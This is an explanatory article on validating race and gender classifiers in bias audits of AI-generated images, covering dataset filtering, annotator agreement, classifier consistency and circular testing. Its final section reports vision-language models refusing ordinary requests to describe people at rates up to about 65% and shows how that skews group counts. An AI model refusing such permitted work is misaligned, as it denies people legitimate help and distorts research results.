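
1. A detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because models' gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million.
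2. They searched the captions for words associated with seven racial or ethnic groups, mostly names of countries and nationalities, and took a million boxes per group.
3. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, chose a group or "unclear" for each box. The models were InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6.
4. The researchers kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested.
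5. They trained a classifier on 20,000 boxes per group and 20,000 that all three models had called unclear, then ran it on all 199.9 million boxes.

The classifier's prediction matched the label for 87.4% of test images (87.3% in the paper's appendix). But the test images had passed the same filter as the training images, so they were unusually easy. The filter kept only 33.5% of the boxes collected for the Black group and 2.7% of those collected for the Latino group.

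Both ambiguous faces and the choice of search words contributed to these losses. The words for the Middle Eastern group included "Jordan" and "Georgia", which also appear in captions about basketball and American football. The Latino list included "Jamaica" and "Haiti", so a Jamaican man found through the word "Jamaica" stayed in the Latino set only if all three models classified him as Latino.

The filter probably also explains why the classifier recognised 91% of the Latino test faces but only 87% of the White ones, even though human annotators often disagreed about who was Latino. The test set included only the few Latino faces on which three models had agreed.

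Across the full dataset, the classifier labelled 28% of boxes White, about four times as many as it labelled Black, and more than half "unclear". On test images, it labelled White people unclear more often than others, but the paper's analysis of its scores on the full dataset suggests that it may label people who look Black unclear more often. The true ratio of White to Black people could therefore be higher or lower than four to one.

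### Does matching human disagreement prove anything?

To check the classifier's labels, two people judged 648 images chosen to cover all its gender and race labels. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. With 648 images, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On this sample, the classifier agreed with a person on race about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

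Equal kappas don't show that an audit would get the same result from the classifier's labels as from the annotators'. Suppose two annotators and a classifier sort 100 faces into White and Latino. The annotators disagree on 20 faces, and each labels 10 of those Latino.

| | Faces | Classifier: White | Classifier: Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both annotators: White** | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Annotators disagree** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
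| **Both annotators: Latino** | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The classifier disagrees with each annotator on 20 faces, as often as the annotators disagree with each other, and kappa is 0.6 for every pair. But each annotator counts 50 Latinos and the classifier counts only 30, because every disagreement is over a face that the annotator labels Latino and the classifier does not. The annotators' disagreements with each other go equally in both directions, so they cancel out in the total.

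Girrbach and colleagues found that people and the classifier tended to confuse the same groups, which is some evidence against such a large skew. However, the 648 images included only about 80 for each race label, and the classifier chose "unclear" more often than people did.

Errors could also depend on the caption. In the study, people labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the dataset overall, and people labelled Black were 51% more common. The classifier learned the label "Middle Eastern" from web pictures, and in this dataset weapons and military service are among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men. If it learned camouflage as a cue, it would label too many armed men Middle Eastern and exaggerate the label's link with crime-related captions.

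This is only a possibility, but the researchers noticed the gender classifier relying on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. They did not choose the 648 images by caption, so their check can't rule it out. Annotators could test it by labelling a few hundred faces cropped from images with crime-related captions, with clothes and weapons out of view.

### The same crowd votes behind many classifiers

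Auditors of generated images usually use a ready-made classifier. The most common is the one Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace, which has the same name as the dataset. Another is DeepFace, a software package for analysing faces. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues tested how often each gave the published label when sorting faces into Asian, Black, Indian and White, and compared them with classifiers of their own:

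| | BFW | RFW | BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairFace** | 87.9% | 88.1% | 82.3% |
| **DeepFace** | 82.3% | 82.3% | 74.4% |
| **One of the new classifiers** | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.5% |

The new classifier was trained to classify race on other pictures from BUPT, which probably helped it on that dataset, but it also did better on the other two. The researchers promised to release its code. FairFace's training code is not public, and when the researchers tried to rebuild FairFace's classifier from the public images, their version reached only 67.5% on RFW. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out which training choices cause FairFace's errors.

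DeepFace and the classifier that Maluleke and colleagues built both learned race partly from the FairFace dataset. They and FairFace's own classifier may therefore all repeat the crowd workers' shared mistakes, so auditors cannot rule out such mistakes by checking that the classifiers agree.

### Different labels for the same person

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues use an entropy score to measure how much a classifier's labels vary between photographs of the same person:

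H = (1/D) × sum over all people of [−(sum over labels k of pₖ × log pₖ) / log C]

D is the number of people, C is the number of categories, and pₖ is the share of one person's photographs that get label k. Labels that never occur for that person add nothing to the score. The score is 0 if each person gets the same label in all their photographs, and 1 if each person's photographs are spread evenly over all the categories. With four categories, someone labelled White in nine photographs and Indian in one scores 0.23.

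For race, FairFace averaged 0.19 on BFW and 0.22 on BUPT, which is about as inconsistent as giving one in ten of each person's photographs a different label from the rest. DeepFace averaged 0.29 and 0.36, and the best new classifier 0.08 and 0.09. Because these are averages, a classifier may be perfectly consistent for most people and very inconsistent for a few.

A low score doesn't mean the labels are right, because a classifier that called everyone White would score 0. A change of label isn't always a mistake either. If an audit needs to know how strangers see a person in a particular picture, the correct label may differ between pictures. Auditors also can't easily use the score for generated faces, since most generated people appear in only one image.

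### How 2026 audits check their labels

Recent audits of generated images differ widely in how well they test their labels. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) counted men and women in 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) examined how words for emotions change who appears in generated portraits. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tested a way to make the people within one picture more diverse. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight generators using 47,040 prompts.

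| | Source of the labels | Check | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | One author judged 50 images | Not tested |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | FairFace | 1,832 generated faces whose prompt named the group | 95.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | FairFace | Real portraits, generated faces whose prompt named the group, and 19 human raters | 90.0% on real portraits |
| Luo and colleagues | InternVL, after extra training on FairFace | Ten annotators labelled 1,000 generated images | 98.6% |

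Gupta and Brown found that DeepFace's gender label matched an author's label for 48 of the 50 images. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. They also reported that 59.1% of the people were White and 0.7% were Indian, but they did not check any race labels.

Wei and colleagues found that prompts for negative emotions produced more men. This could be an artefact if FairFace misclassified angry women as men. They tested it on faces generated from prompts that named both the emotion and the gender, and it correctly labelled at least 97% of each gender under every emotion. FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so they merged these and Middle Eastern faces into "Others", which means the audit can't show whether a generator leaves out Latinos. The human raters also confused the three groups.

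Luo and colleagues write that their model surpassed "human-level consensus in ambiguous cases". Their test can't show this, because they counted the annotators' labels as the right answers.

Some questions don't require a race label for each face. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also asked 65 people which of two pictures showed a more diverse group. The raters chose the new method's picture in 88% to 91% of comparisons, which supports the paper's main claim without relying on FairFace.

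### When is a gap too large to be a labelling error?

DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in Gupta and Brown's images as men. They argue that labelling errors could not plausibly explain such a large departure from 50%. With every term as a share of all images:

measured share of men = true share of men + women labelled as men − men labelled as women

If the true share of women were 50%, DeepFace would have to have mislabeled more than half of them as men, even if it made no mistakes about men. The check on 50 images makes that very unlikely, so the true share of women is very likely below 50%.

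It is much weaker for their second headline result. In ten occupations that they class as historically female, 57.6% of the people were labelled as men. A net error of 7.6% of images would be enough to explain the male majority. DeepFace mislabelled the gender of 7.3% of faces in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test and 14.6% in one by Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues, where its accuracy also differed unusually widely between men and women. If most of its mistakes were women labelled as men, the generators may have shown about equal numbers of men and women. That would still be too few women, since women hold at least 65% of the US jobs in nine of the ten occupations.

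Small differences between generators are even weaker evidence. Men made up 77.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81.0% of those from its successor, SDXL. That gap is statistically significant, but the test doesn't account for labelling errors. If DeepFace mislabelled slightly more women as men in one model's images, perhaps because the faces were less clear, the errors could produce a four-point gap.

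A finding that a group is rare can be credible despite labelling error. Wei and colleagues found that young Black women made up 1.3% of faces, about a quarter of the share they would expect from an unbiased generator. Labelling error could explain this gap only if FairFace missed at least three quarters of the young Black women, far more than its tests suggest.

The argument therefore holds when the net error in the relevant direction is smaller than the gap. Overall accuracy can't establish this, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors or whether they are more common in some of the groups or conditions being compared.

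### When the prompt, the image and the labels share a stereotype

A prompt such as "a group of three Black women" specifies a race for the generated faces, but the people are invented and so have no self-reported race. The generator is also likely to produce women whose appearance matches what web captions associate with "Black". A classifier that learned the same association will label them as intended. High accuracy on these images shows that the prompt, the image and the label agree, but not that the classifier can handle the more varied faces that a prompt such as "a carpenter" may produce.

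How well CLIP appears to label race can depend heavily on the test. When Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used it to classify generated faces, its label matched the race named in the prompt for 95.3% of them. But both image generators used CLIP to interpret prompts, so CLIP had helped shape the images it classified. When Luo and colleagues compared CLIP with human annotators, it was right about race for only 71.4% of images. The two tests also used different images and racial categories, so CLIP's influence on the generated faces may explain only part of the difference.

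Testing a model against labels it produced is circular, but sometimes harmless. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues needed gender labels for BUPT, so they ran FairFace on several photographs of each person and used the most common prediction. FairFace then scored 98% against these labels. The researchers had checked the labels for 500 people and found more than 99.5% correct, so any distortion was small.

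An independent check of the classifier requires people to label a random sample of the audit's own images without seeing the prompts. These annotators may share the generator's stereotypes too, but if the audit is about how viewers see the people in the images, the classifier should reproduce the annotators' judgement.

### Faces that models refuse to label

Vision-language models sometimes refuse to describe people. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six models ten generated pictures for each of five groups and asked questions such as "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?" Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused far more often:

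| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL** | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| **Phi-3.5-Vision** | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

The paper's abstract gives refusal rates of 0 to 65% across groups, but most of that range reflects differences between models. Within a single model, the largest gap between groups is about 16 percentage points. With only ten pictures per group, a few unusual ones could account for much of that gap, although the researchers report that the pattern persisted with real photographs from FairFace. The researchers never asked the models for a race label, so refusal rates in an audit could be quite different.

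If a labelling model did refuse at such rates, it would distort the count of each group. Suppose a generator produces 500 Asian and 500 Black faces, and the model refuses as often as Qwen2-VL did. It would label 246 Asian and 323 Black faces, so the auditor would report that 43% of the faces were Asian instead of 50%, even if every label it gave was correct.

Luo and colleagues' system retries an image when the model answers "unknown" and discards it if that keeps happening. This avoids guesses but could hide such a distortion. Phi-3.5-Vision was also one of the three models whose votes were used to filter the LAION-400M training images. If it answered "unclear" more often for Asian faces, fewer of them would have passed the filter. The researchers trained on equal numbers from each group, which would have corrected the shortage but not any change in the kind of Asian faces that remained.

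An auditor can check for this by counting the images the model did not label and asking people to label a random sample of them. If 30 of 100 sampled faces look Asian to the annotators, compared with 10 of 100 faces the model did label, the published share of Asian faces is too low.
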